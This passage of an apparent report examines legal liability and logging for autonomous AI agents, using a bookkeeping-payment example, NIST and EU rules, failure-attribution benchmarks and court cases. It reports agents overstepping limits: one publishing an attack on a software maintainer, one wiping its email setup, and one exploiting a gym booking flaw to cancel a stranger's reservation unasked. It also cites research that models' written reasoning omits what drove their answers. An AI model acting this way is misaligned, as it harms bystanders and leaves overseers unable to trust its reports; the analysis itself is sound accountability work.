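If every agent had to identify the person behind it, services would learn a great deal about people who have harmed nobody. Flanagan contrasts someone who visits a few airline websites with someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's requests could reveal the condition, the budget and the interview. Services could use a shared identifier to combine what they know about that person. Chan and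 colleagues add that governments could force hosting companies to reveal users, and that services might unfairly turn away people who resemble past fraudsters. South and colleagues acknowledge that their own design lets the login provider see which services an agent uses.

One reply is that a service often needs proof of authority but not a name. A login provider can give each service a different pseudonym for the same user, so the services can't match their records. Another kind of credential lets the holder reveal single facts, such as that a payment is within an approved limit, and keep the rest private. South and colleagues discuss both methods, which add complexity. Chan and colleagues would limit any ID requirement to settings where an agent can do serious harm, such as making large payments or contacting people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

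These replies are convincing about access but less so about liability, because a victim who wants to sue needs a name. As a compromise, the hosting company or a registry could hold the name and release it under a court order. Matplotlib's maintainers would then have seen only a pseudonym when MJ Rathbun proposed its change, and Shambaugh could have asked a court for the operator's name after the attack. The list of names would still be a target for thieves and for governments that ignore the rules. That risk seems worth taking for agents that move money, since the bank knows its customer anyway, but it is harder to justify for agents that only read public websites.

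### Official work

The main American effort is NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* presents it as a programme to help agents work securely for their users and across different systems. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

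Another NIST centre is working on identity in more detail. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and how to link that action to a human's approval. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November the demonstration project was still being planned. Booth and colleagues limit its first phase to agents inside organisations, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. External agents from untrusted sources may be covered later. The bookkeeping practice could use the result to manage its own agent, but a maintainer approached by an unknown agent would have to wait for any later phase.

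The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler in September 2026, is one of two bills in Congress that would give NIST more to do. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* explains that NIST would have a year from enactment to write standards for deploying agents securely, covering tamper-proof logs and ways to verify what agents do. Organisations would keep a continuous inventory of their agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push firms bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Gottheimer wants companies to know who is behind the agents on their networks. An inventory would help with the agents a company runs itself, but for a visiting agent, the company would still depend on what the agent's operator chose to disclose.

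Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, is mainly about competition. It would let consumers appoint an outside agent to use large online platforms for them, on the same terms as the consumers themselves. In return, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and keep records open to audit. NIST would identify or develop protocols for limited delegation that a platform can verify and a user can revoke. One aim listed in *AI AGENT Act*, his office's summary of an earlier draft, is to show websites that an agent has valid authorisation.

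Registration under Warner's bill would identify the company that provides an agent, and the delegation protocols would have to link the agent to its user. The bill assumes that consumers get their agents from such companies, so it poorly fits people who set up open-source software independently, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless they pass first.

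Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call the problem that technical standards leave behind the "legal attribution gap". For every act of an agent, they argue, the law must be able to establish:

- which legal person the agent acts for;
- whether that person had authority to do the act and passed it on;
- whether the person had legal capacity, which a child may lack;
- what rights and obligations follow;
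- whether anyone can enforce them;
- who is liable for any harm, and for how much.

The bookkeeping credential answers the first of these and part of the second. It shows that the practice's key signed the grant, but not that the employee who used the key was entitled to, or that the client had ever agreed to let software make payments. As a remedy, Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a registry ties each agent to an identified legal person. Machine-readable contract terms would accompany the agent, and software would test each act against those terms and the applicable law as it happens. The registry would be independent of the companies that build agents, to avoid a conflict of interest. Its public record would leave out names, which partly addresses Flanagan's concern.

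Registration is the more practical part of the plan because it deals with a fact that can be checked in advance. A court normally decides liability afterwards, by asking whether a reasonable firm in the practice's position would have let $100,000 go out without a second check. Blycha and colleagues accept that ordinary common-law liability would remain and that agents outside the registry would be a weak point. They expect the reduction in harm to grow with the share of participants who register. Simulations comparing AULA with existing safeguards were still running when they published in November 2026, so they did not yet have figures to support that expectation.

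## Logging who directed what, and finding the cause in the log

Tracing the source of the bookkeeping agent's wrong account number depends on the log, the running record that software keeps of the agent's work. The log may lack the relevant entry, or someone may have altered it. Even if the log is complete and unaltered, people may still disagree about the cause.

### What the log has to hold

To find out who directed an act, an investigator works backwards from the act to an instruction. For a persistent agent, that requires a record of:

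- the instruction the agent was following, who gave it and when;
- the memory entries the agent read, and who or what wrote each one;
- the model version, standing instructions and tools in use, with any recent changes;
- each tool call and the tool's own reply;
- any approval, including who gave it and what that person saw;
- any hand-off to another agent, and what passed in each direction.

Many logs record only what the agents produced, not what they read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had a language model look for the step at which each run went wrong. It found the right step in 30% of cases with full logs, but in only 17% when the inputs and the description of the system were left out. Without the inputs, an output such as "pay account 4417" looks the same whether the agent misread a note or the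 note itself was wrong.

In a log, an agent's stored instructions matter as much as the day's messages. *TRACE* (2026) includes a test case in which an instruction file gives a payments agent an outdated threshold of $50,000 instead of the $25,000 set by company policy. The agent sends a $45,000 invoice to the ordinary payments team instead of to procurement, and later steps proceed despite a flag that calls for a procurement review. If the log held only the messages, this would look like an agent ignoring a warning. An investigator would need to know which file the agent had read to find the outdated figure.

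The table shows what the bookkeeping agent's log might contain if the software had garbled the account number. The supplier's real account ends in 4471.

| Entry | When | Who or what acted | What happened | Approval | Hash of previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 2 | Employee A, logged in | Told the agent to pay the supplier's invoices on arrival, to the account ending 4471; the software saved this as note 12 | Employee A's own instruction | – |
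| 2 | Month 6 | Memory software, model version 1 | Condensed notes 1 to 60 into note 61, which gives the account as 4417 | None | 7c1e |
| 3 | Month 9, 09:30 | Agent, model version 2 | Handed an emailed invoice to a sub-agent, which returned the supplier's name and the sum of $100,000 | None | a90b |
| 4 | Month 9, 09:31 | Agent, model version 2 | Read note 61 and asked the bank to pay $100,000 to the account ending 4417 | None, as the sum was under the $120,000 limit | 03fd |
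| 5 | Month 9, 09:31 | Client's bank | Accepted the payment and returned a reference number | Automatic checks | e25a |

The investigator follows entry 4 to note 61. Entry 2 shows that the memory software made that note from older ones, and entry 1 shows that the employee had supplied the right number. If the employee had mistyped it, 4417 would already appear in entry 1. If a fraudster had planted the wrong number, the log would list an emailed invoice as the note's source. Suspicion therefore shifts from the practice's staff to the firm that built the memory software, although the client could still argue that the practice should have checked such a large payment.

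This works only if the log keeps note 12 after the agent stops using that note. The agent should also be unable to edit the log, since an agent can wipe its own files. In Shapira and colleagues' study, one agent wiped its email setup.

### Making changes to the log visible

The last column of the table makes the log tamper-evident. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. Changing a single digit of the text produces a different hash, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to write another text that produces the same one. Each entry carries the hash of the entry before it:

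hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the content of entry n, H is the hash function, and hₙ is the resulting fingerprint, which the software copies into entry n + 1.

Suppose the builder changes 4417 to 4471 in entry 2 after the loss. The hash of entry 2 then no longer matches the "a90b" stored in entry 3. But the builder could make the chain consistent again by recomputing every later hash. The software therefore regularly sends the latest hash, called a checkpoint, to an outside party such as an auditor, who signs it with the date and keeps it. A rewritten chain ends in a different hash from the one the auditor holds. The auditor sees only the hash, not the invoices or names. With daily checkpoints, the builder still has up to a day to rewrite recent entries.

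Neither the chain nor the checkpoints reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the software had never written entry 2, the other four entries would still form a valid chain. An entry that was false when written, for instance because someone else was using Employee A's login, also passes, because the hashes only detect later changes to the log.

Outsiders' records can expose some omissions from the log. The bank has its own record of the payment, so a missing log entry for it would be noticeable, and the email provider may still have the invoice. But no outsider sees the software condense its notes, so the entry recording that step, which is the most useful one in the example, is also the easiest to leave out unnoticed.

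### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act sets specific logging duties only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

- Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after release.
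- Article 19 requires the provider, which is the firm that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for operators, again for the logs they control.

Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change these periods. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

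None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to Cooley's *digital ai omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, that regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products.

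An agent that only keeps books and pays invoices probably falls outside the high-risk list. Even if the Act covered it, six months would be too short. The employee gave the instruction in month 2 and the agent made the payment in month 9, so a firm that deleted entries after six months would have lost the proof that the employee supplied the right number. In England, the client would ordinarily have six years to sue in contract or negligence. A persistent agent's operator would do better to keep a record of where each memory entry came from for as long as the agent can use the entry, and then until the time for claims has run out. Article 12 also doesn't require most systems to record who gave an instruction.

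### Compulsory records for teams of agents

Logging is harder when several companies' agents work on one task. An agent built by one firm may choose another firm's agent mid-task, and that agent may call on a third. The operator may not know that the others took part. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that a victim then has almost no way to prove which agent caused the harm, because most such systems don't record what passed between the agents.

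Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every hand-off, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. A standard identifier would connect each agent to its developer. Srinivasan also wants legislators to write rules for harm from a combination of agents that no human chose, possibly with a rebuttable presumption against the developer of the agent that coordinated the others.

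Some of the technical parts already exist. Srinivasan points to OpenTelemetry, a project that has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls across a chain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes a longer record, called "decision–action lineage", that runs from the source data through the decision to its effects, with one entry for each hand-off.

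A legal duty to log hand-offs between companies seems justified, since each firm would otherwise benefit when its partners kept no record. It would work best if both firms logged each hand-off under a shared number, so that either firm's log would reveal an entry missing from the other's. Hobbyists would often ignore the duty, so it would do little about agents like MJ Rathbun. Congress has not imposed such a duty, and even the Stop Rogue AI Act would leave its log standards voluntary for most organisations.

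### How often the cause can be found

With a complete log, an investigator can trace the wrong account number by looking up who wrote the note. Many failures are harder to trace. An agent may have had the right information and misunderstood it, and someone then has to judge which of many steps went wrong. Engineers call this failure attribution and increasingly use language models for it. In research on failure attribution, an "agent" is often one program in a team, such as a planner or a web searcher, so finding the responsible agent doesn't identify a person or firm that could be liable.

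Much of the research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure, the decisive step and the reason. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports that the 126 runs from automatically generated systems average 8.7 steps and the 58 from hand-built systems average 51.6. In the original experiments, a model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly picked the half that seemed to contain the error. The best of the three methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

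Results have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 52.7% in identifying the step, among the strongest results of 2026. The method first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements and checks whether a correct action at each one would have turned failure into success. In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings and answered five instead of six. One agent had retrieved a correct table, but another had overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the lists. The method correctly identified the comparison as the cause, not the retrieval or the final answer that repeated the mistake.

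Newer models also do better, even without a special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the failing step. It was right in 50.8% of the automatically generated cases they tested and 35.7% of the hand-built ones. Luo and colleagues' method selects related steps and removes repeated text before one model reads the result. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it found 46.2% of the failing steps in Who&When. The model also had the correct answer to each task, which is plausible in a lawsuit, since the client knows which account should have received the money.

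Logs from persistent agents are much longer than these. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Their best method found the exact step in 24.1% of the runs and the responsible role in 51.1%, compared with 40.3% for always naming the most common role for each type of task. Changing the model helped somewhat, and the best one found the exact step in 31.5% of a sample of 200 runs. Even these logs each cover a single task rather than nine months of work.

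Scores are much higher on planted errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then introducing a mistake. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank log entries by how likely each was to be the decisive error. The table compares its results on planted and natural errors with those of the other methods.

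| Test | Kind of failure | Average steps per run | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | 22 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| LongRCA | Natural | 156 | Zhang and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| TraceElephant, the test set by Chen and colleagues | Natural | About 27 | Duan and colleagues | – | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | Planted | About 6 | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 88.5% |

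Duan and colleagues had far fewer natural failures to train on, which may explain part of the drop from 88.5% to 27.1%. But the score of an ordinary language model without this training also fell, from 62.3% to 23.9%. The planted errors are probably easier to find, partly because the runs containing them are shorter and partly because planting an error leaves traces.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such traces. In two of the systems in Who&When Pro, a simple program that read each step's reasoning in isolation picked out the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs. It couldn't compare a step with earlier ones, so it must have relied on features of the text. In one system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on those examples lost 31 to 99 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added more reasoning after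 the error. An expert witness who says a tool is 90% accurate should therefore have to say what kind of failures it was tested on.

People also disagree about the right answer. For LongRCA, pairs of annotators chose the same responsible role in 66.1% of cases and the same step in only 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, the answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements before anyone used the labels, but a score against those labels doesn't show how debatable some of them were.

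Part of the difficulty is that researchers define the cause of a failure differently. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, and if a later agent had the job of catching a mistake, they blame that agent for missing it. Suppose the practice had used a second agent to check account numbers before payment. The cause would be the garbled note from month 6 under the first definition and the failed check in month 9 under the second. A court doesn't have to choose one, because the law accepts that a loss can have several causes. The log could support a claim over either error, but dividing the loss among several causes takes a further judgement.

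For now, these tools are better at narrowing a search than at settling a dispute. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the marked error in 71.7% of the Who&When cases, which could save an investigator a lot of reading. A firm can then test a suspected cause by running the task again with one thing changed. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. The system varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately where it can, and keeps the label "unknown" if it cannot isolate the cause. In Chen and colleagues' tests, re-running tasks raised the share of steps found from 30.3% to 33.3%. For the bookkeeping agent, a re-run would need the old model, which the developer may have withdrawn by then, and a copy of the memory as it stood in month 9.

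### The agent's own explanation

An agent that paid the wrong account may give a plausible but inaccurate explanation when asked why, even if its model hasn't changed since the payment. If the model has changed, the explanation comes from a different model, which has to work out the reason from the log like anyone else.

Reasoning that the agent wrote before acting is better evidence, but it can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. The test used an older model and artificial hints, so the exact figure may not carry over to current agents. Still, the bookkeeping agent's log could contain sensible reasoning about an invoice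 without mentioning the note that determined the account number.

Zheng and colleagues found a related gap in models judging other agents' logs. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. For one model, a classifier identified the failing step in 47.6% of the shorter runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. This suggests that a model's answer can leave out information present in its internal activity. The comparison favours the classifier, though, because only the classifier had learned from labelled examples.

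An investigator should therefore treat an agent's explanation as a claim to check. If the agent wrote that it had confirmed the account with the supplier, the log should contain a record of an email or a call. If the agent wrote that note 61 caused the payment, a re-run without that note should produce a different payment. Written reasoning can still help a victim show that a risk was visible. In IMDA's hypothetical case, software could have stopped Alice's assistant once it had classed the hack as high-impact.

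### Private data in the log

A log complete enough for an investigator also records people's affairs in detail. The bookkeeping agent's log would contain clients' invoices, bank details and messages from staff. An agent that sorts someone's email might copy every message it reads into its log. Keeping everything in case of a lawsuit conflicts with European and British data protection law, which requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

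The practice could keep the messages in an encrypted store and put only their hashes in the log. Each hash should include a secret random value, because otherwise someone could work out a short account number by trying every possibility. If the practice later deletes a message, the chain remains valid, but the log would show only that the agent had read something, which is little use if that message was the source of the error.

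Courts have already had to weigh these interests. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, and in November 2025 to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Most of the people in those conversations had nothing to do with the dispute. A court could protect outsiders better by letting an independent expert search an agent's full log and give the parties only the entries for the steps that led to the harmful act.

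### When the defendant holds the log

The client in the bookkeeping case has no log of its own. The practice, the builder and the model developer each hold part of the record, and each might prefer to keep its part from the client. MJ Rathbun's operator went further and deleted the agent's machine.

In American federal courts, the client could demand relevant records from the firms it sued and subpoena them from others. Once a firm can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records. If records are lost because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the firm meant to keep them from the other side. English courts can also order disclosure, and they may draw an adverse inference when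 a party has no good explanation for missing evidence.

The American rule covers lost records, so it does little about records that were never made. A builder that had never logged how its software condensed notes would have lost no records, and it might even be better off than a careful competitor whose log proved the mistake.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, has stronger disclosure rules. If an injured person makes a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive doesn't cover a purely financial loss like the client's. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have created a similar presumption of carelessness against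 operators and creators of high-risk systems who refused to disclose evidence, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

In 2019, a Commission expert group had proposed a more direct remedy for missing logs. If a product lacked the records it should have kept, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, a court would presume whatever fact the records would have helped to prove. The defendant could present evidence against it. In the bookkeeping case, the court would presume that the builder's software had garbled the number. The builder could respond by producing the employee's original message, if it already contained the mistake.

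Courts could fairly hold a missing log entry against a builder that could have kept it cheaply, since the client had no chance to keep it. Doing so would be unfair to a firm that had deleted personal data because the law required it to. Lawmakers would therefore have to specify which entries a firm must keep, and for how long, before courts could hold a missing one against it.

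## When the operator answers for the agent

The accountancy practice is the easiest party for the client to find, because it is named in their contract and signed the agent's credential. To recover the $100,000, the client also needs a legal rule that makes the practice pay. Courts have such rules for contracts, false statements, employees' wrongs and carelessness, but developed them for people and simpler machines.

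### Contracts the agent makes

Suppose the bookkeeping agent answers a sales email and accepts a one-year software subscription for the practice at $900 a month. Nobody at the practice saw the email, but in the United States the practice may well have a contract. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under section 14, a program can form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody on the program's side reviewed the terms. A federal statute applies a similar rule in New York.

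Under UETA's official comments, a program is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters thought programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left the courts to interpret the Act accordingly.

Section 14 answers the objection that no human took part, but the practice could still argue that the agent had no authority to buy subscriptions. With a human employee, a court would look first for actual authority, meaning what the employer had permitted, and then for apparent authority, which exists when the employer's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the employee has permission. A court would have to apply these ideas to software by analogy. If the practice had given the agent an email address in the firm's name and paid for its earlier orders, the seller could reasonably rely on the new one, unless it had seen a credential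 that limited the agent to paying invoices. The agent cannot create apparent authority by saying that it has permission, because the seller's belief must come from something the operator did.

Mistaken deals are harder cases. *Quoine v B2C2* concerned trades that B2C2's software made on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault left the exchange with very few open orders. B2C2's software normally calculated prices from those orders, and without them it fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. Quoine's software, which was closing out other customers' loans, bought ether for them at that price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued and won.

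Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 had taken advantage of this. Because no human had been watching the trades, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades. He had set the fallback price as a precaution and had not believed that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, so the trades stood. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. In his view, the court should have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone wrong.

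The majority stressed that B2C2's software did only what its programmer had written. A language model doesn't work that way. Nobody wrote a rule telling the bookkeeping agent when to buy subscriptions, and the engineers who trained its model have never heard of the practice. A court could instead consider what the operator knew when it configured the agent and what it later learned from the agent's reports. Mance's test would be easier to apply because it doesn't depend on finding a programmer. It would also release operators from their agents' most obvious mistakes, but the businesses that deal with them would have less certainty.

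English lawyers have less guidance on this point because, as Whittaker notes, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) left contract formation out of its 2026 statement on AI harms. In any country, contract law mainly helps people who have a contract with the operator. Someone like Shambaugh, whom MJ Rathbun attacked in a blog post, needs a different legal basis for a claim.

### Statements made in the operator's name

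An operator can also be liable for what its agent tells people. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a flight and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the airline's website contradicted this (Sookman, 2024). The airline admitted that the chatbot's answer was misleading, but argued that the same message had linked to the correct policy (Pinsent Masons).

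Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was false, that it made the statement carelessly, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal accepted all of this and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It reasoned that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another, and that the airline was responsible for all of it, including the chatbot.

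Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions would have been a poor defence even if the chatbot had been a legal person. Hoyle (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, points out that by putting the chatbot on its website, the airline gave it apparent authority to answer customers.

The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and nobody argued the airline's side in depth. Daly (2024) notes in an email discussion of the case that an employee represented the airline because the tribunal generally doesn't allow lawyers. Even so, Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, found no other decision directly on the point.

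In June 2026 a German court went further and held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries, and described them as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier explains that ordinary search helps people find what others have written, whereas Google's software rewrites the material. The ruling may be overturned on appeal. Google had also built the system it was running, so the ruling gives little guidance on the liability of an operator that rents an agent from someone else.

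Lavy, Munden and colleagues do address such operators in the UKJT's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. As A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises it, a court is likely to treat a chatbot's statement as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. The risk is lower if the business makes clear that an AI wrote the text and that nobody reviewed it. Deceit is harder to prove, because a human must have known the statement was false or not cared whether it was true.

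Defamation follows a different rule. Under the final statement, a person counts as publishing an AI's words if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). This is more likely if they reviewed the text first, or deployed the AI to publish to the public in the course of business. MJ Rathbun's operator denied reading the attack and was not running a business, but had told the agent to blog often. Shambaugh could argue that this instruction authorised whatever the agent published, and the operator could reply that it authorised only posts about software. The rule also gives operators an awkward incentive not to read posts before they go out, since doing so makes them more likely to count as the publisher.

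### Vicarious liability

In English law, vicarious liability doesn't cover an AI's own failures, because an AI is not a person. If it did, someone harmed by an agent would not have to prove that the operator had been careless. The practice would still be vicariously liable if its employee had carelessly typed the wrong account number, because the wrong would then be the employee's.

Some lawyers would extend the rule to AI agents by analogy. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes this extension as plausible in American law. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) cites a fuller proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, who would hold a corporation liable for an algorithm as it would be for an employee if the corporation controls the algorithm and benefits from its work.

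A court that accepted the analogy would first have to decide what counts as a wrong by software. The simplest test would be whether a human doing the same thing in the same job would be careless. A clerk who turned 4471 into 4417 and paid out $100,000 probably would be. The practice would then be liable regardless of how it chose or supervised the agent.

The court would also have to decide whether the act fell within the scope of employment. Judges have long distinguished employees who do their job badly from employees who pursue their own ends. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver obstructed a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden it. The company was liable because he was trying to win passengers for the company. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee with a grudge put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online,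 and the supermarket was not liable.

Most departures by AI agents resemble the bus driver's. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task is still working for the operator. If a fraudster tricks an agent into paying a false invoice, the agent is like a deceived clerk, whose mistake still falls within the job. An agent would act outside the scope of its job if it used the practice's computers for something unconnected with any assigned task. A court couldn't usefully ask about the agent's motive, but it could check the log to see whether the act served an assigned task.

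The analogy also leaves open who the employer is. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who injured someone. The hirer had told the driver what to lift, but the authority was liable because it still controlled how he worked the crane. The bookkeeping practice likewise tells the agent what to do, while the builder largely determines how the agent does it. Under the employment analogy, a victim could therefore have a claim against the builder instead of the operator.

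English law has a narrower rule that does not require a human wrongdoer. A person who owes a non-delegable duty remains liable even after giving the work to someone else. The UKJT's example is a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust is likely to be liable even if it took all reasonable steps, and it can then seek a contribution from the developer. Employers owe a similar duty to give staff a safe system of work. Courts have recognised few such duties, and it would be hard to argue that ordinary bookkeeping involves one.

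### Carelessness in choosing and supervising the agent

The most widely available claim is that the operator was itself negligent. An employer can be negligent in hiring someone unsuitable or ignoring signs of trouble, whether or not vicarious liability applies, and an operator can make the same mistakes with an agent. For professionals, Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) lists examples from the UKJT, including failing to investigate a system before using it, test that it suits the task, understand its limits or keep it under human oversight. Courts will judge these failures by what competent members of the profession do, which will change as the tools improve. A professional could also be negligent for not using AI.

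The UKJT doubts that operators will often escape liability by arguing that the agent's own decision came between their carelessness and the harm. It compares an autonomous AI with a child, whose deliberate act usually doesn't release an adult who should have prevented it (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UKJT considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. An operator can therefore be liable without having predicted the exact act. For example, anyone who lets software pay bills can foresee that it may pay the wrong account.

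The law on animals gives more weight to what the keeper knew. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species such as a tiger is liable for the harm it does, even without proof of carelessness. For a dog or a horse, strict liability depends partly on whether the keeper knew of the characteristic that caused the harm. Most business agents are more like the dog, because they are ordinarily safe but may have individual habits. The operator of a persistent agent has months to notice those habits. MJ Rathbun's operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh, and would have found it very hard to call a second attack unforeseeable. The comparison weakens once a builder replaces the model, because the operator's experience may no longer apply.

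Negligence claims against operators commonly fail for two reasons. The first is that an operator who took reasonable care is not liable, even if the agent erred. The second is that many harms by software agents are purely financial. English and American courts readily compensate victims for injury and property damage caused by carelessness, but they usually refuse claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the victim.

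Proof is another obstacle, although courts can help. In English law, if the operator should have recorded something and did not, a judge may treat the claimant's evidence generously and the operator's critically. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, says a court can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when an autonomous car runs a red light. A payment to a stranger's account also suggests a mistake, but it doesn't show whether the operator or a creator made it.

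### The fitness-class case

An Australian case from August 2026, described in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier 2026), is a good test of these rules. Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes for him. Within minutes, it told him it could book several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a full class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and tested this on the person who was first on the list. It then reported that Andrew had moved up to third.

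Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that Andrew asked the agent to put back the person it had removed, but it couldn't. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government security agency, stressed that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal, which ASD (2026) calls an unintended way of achieving the task. Whether anyone committed a crime depends on the law of hacking and intent.

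Contract law would help the gym more than the person who lost the place. If Andrew accepted the gym's booking terms, he may have broken them through his agent, but the person on the waiting list had no contract with him. Andrew also couldn't easily insist on keeping the early bookings, because he knew about the loophole by the time he made his second request. A court therefore wouldn't need to examine what a programmer knew, as the court did in *Quoine*.

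Vicarious liability would fail because the agent isn't a person. If courts applied it by analogy, the removal would fall within the scope of the agent's work, since it was an attempt to do what Andrew had asked.

Andrew's two requests look different in negligence. A person who asks for a gym booking has little reason to expect software to search for security flaws. But before the second request, the agent had told Andrew that it could get around the booking limit, so he could foresee that it might use another flaw. A simple instruction not to touch other people's bookings might have prevented the harm. AInauten's *AI agents aren’t legally responsible for any harm that they cause*, which summarises a Guardian article, reports a similar argument from the law professor Jeannie Paterson, that a deployer can be responsible for foreseeable harm without intending it.

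The claim would still probably fail, because courts do not normally award damages in negligence for losing a place on a waiting list. If the agent had cancelled a stranger's medical appointment and the delay had made the stranger's illness worse, Andrew's position would be much weaker. Vos (2026), the senior English judge who chairs the UKJT, mentioned the gym case in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* but declined to say how Australian law would resolve it.

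### The bookkeeping agent's payment

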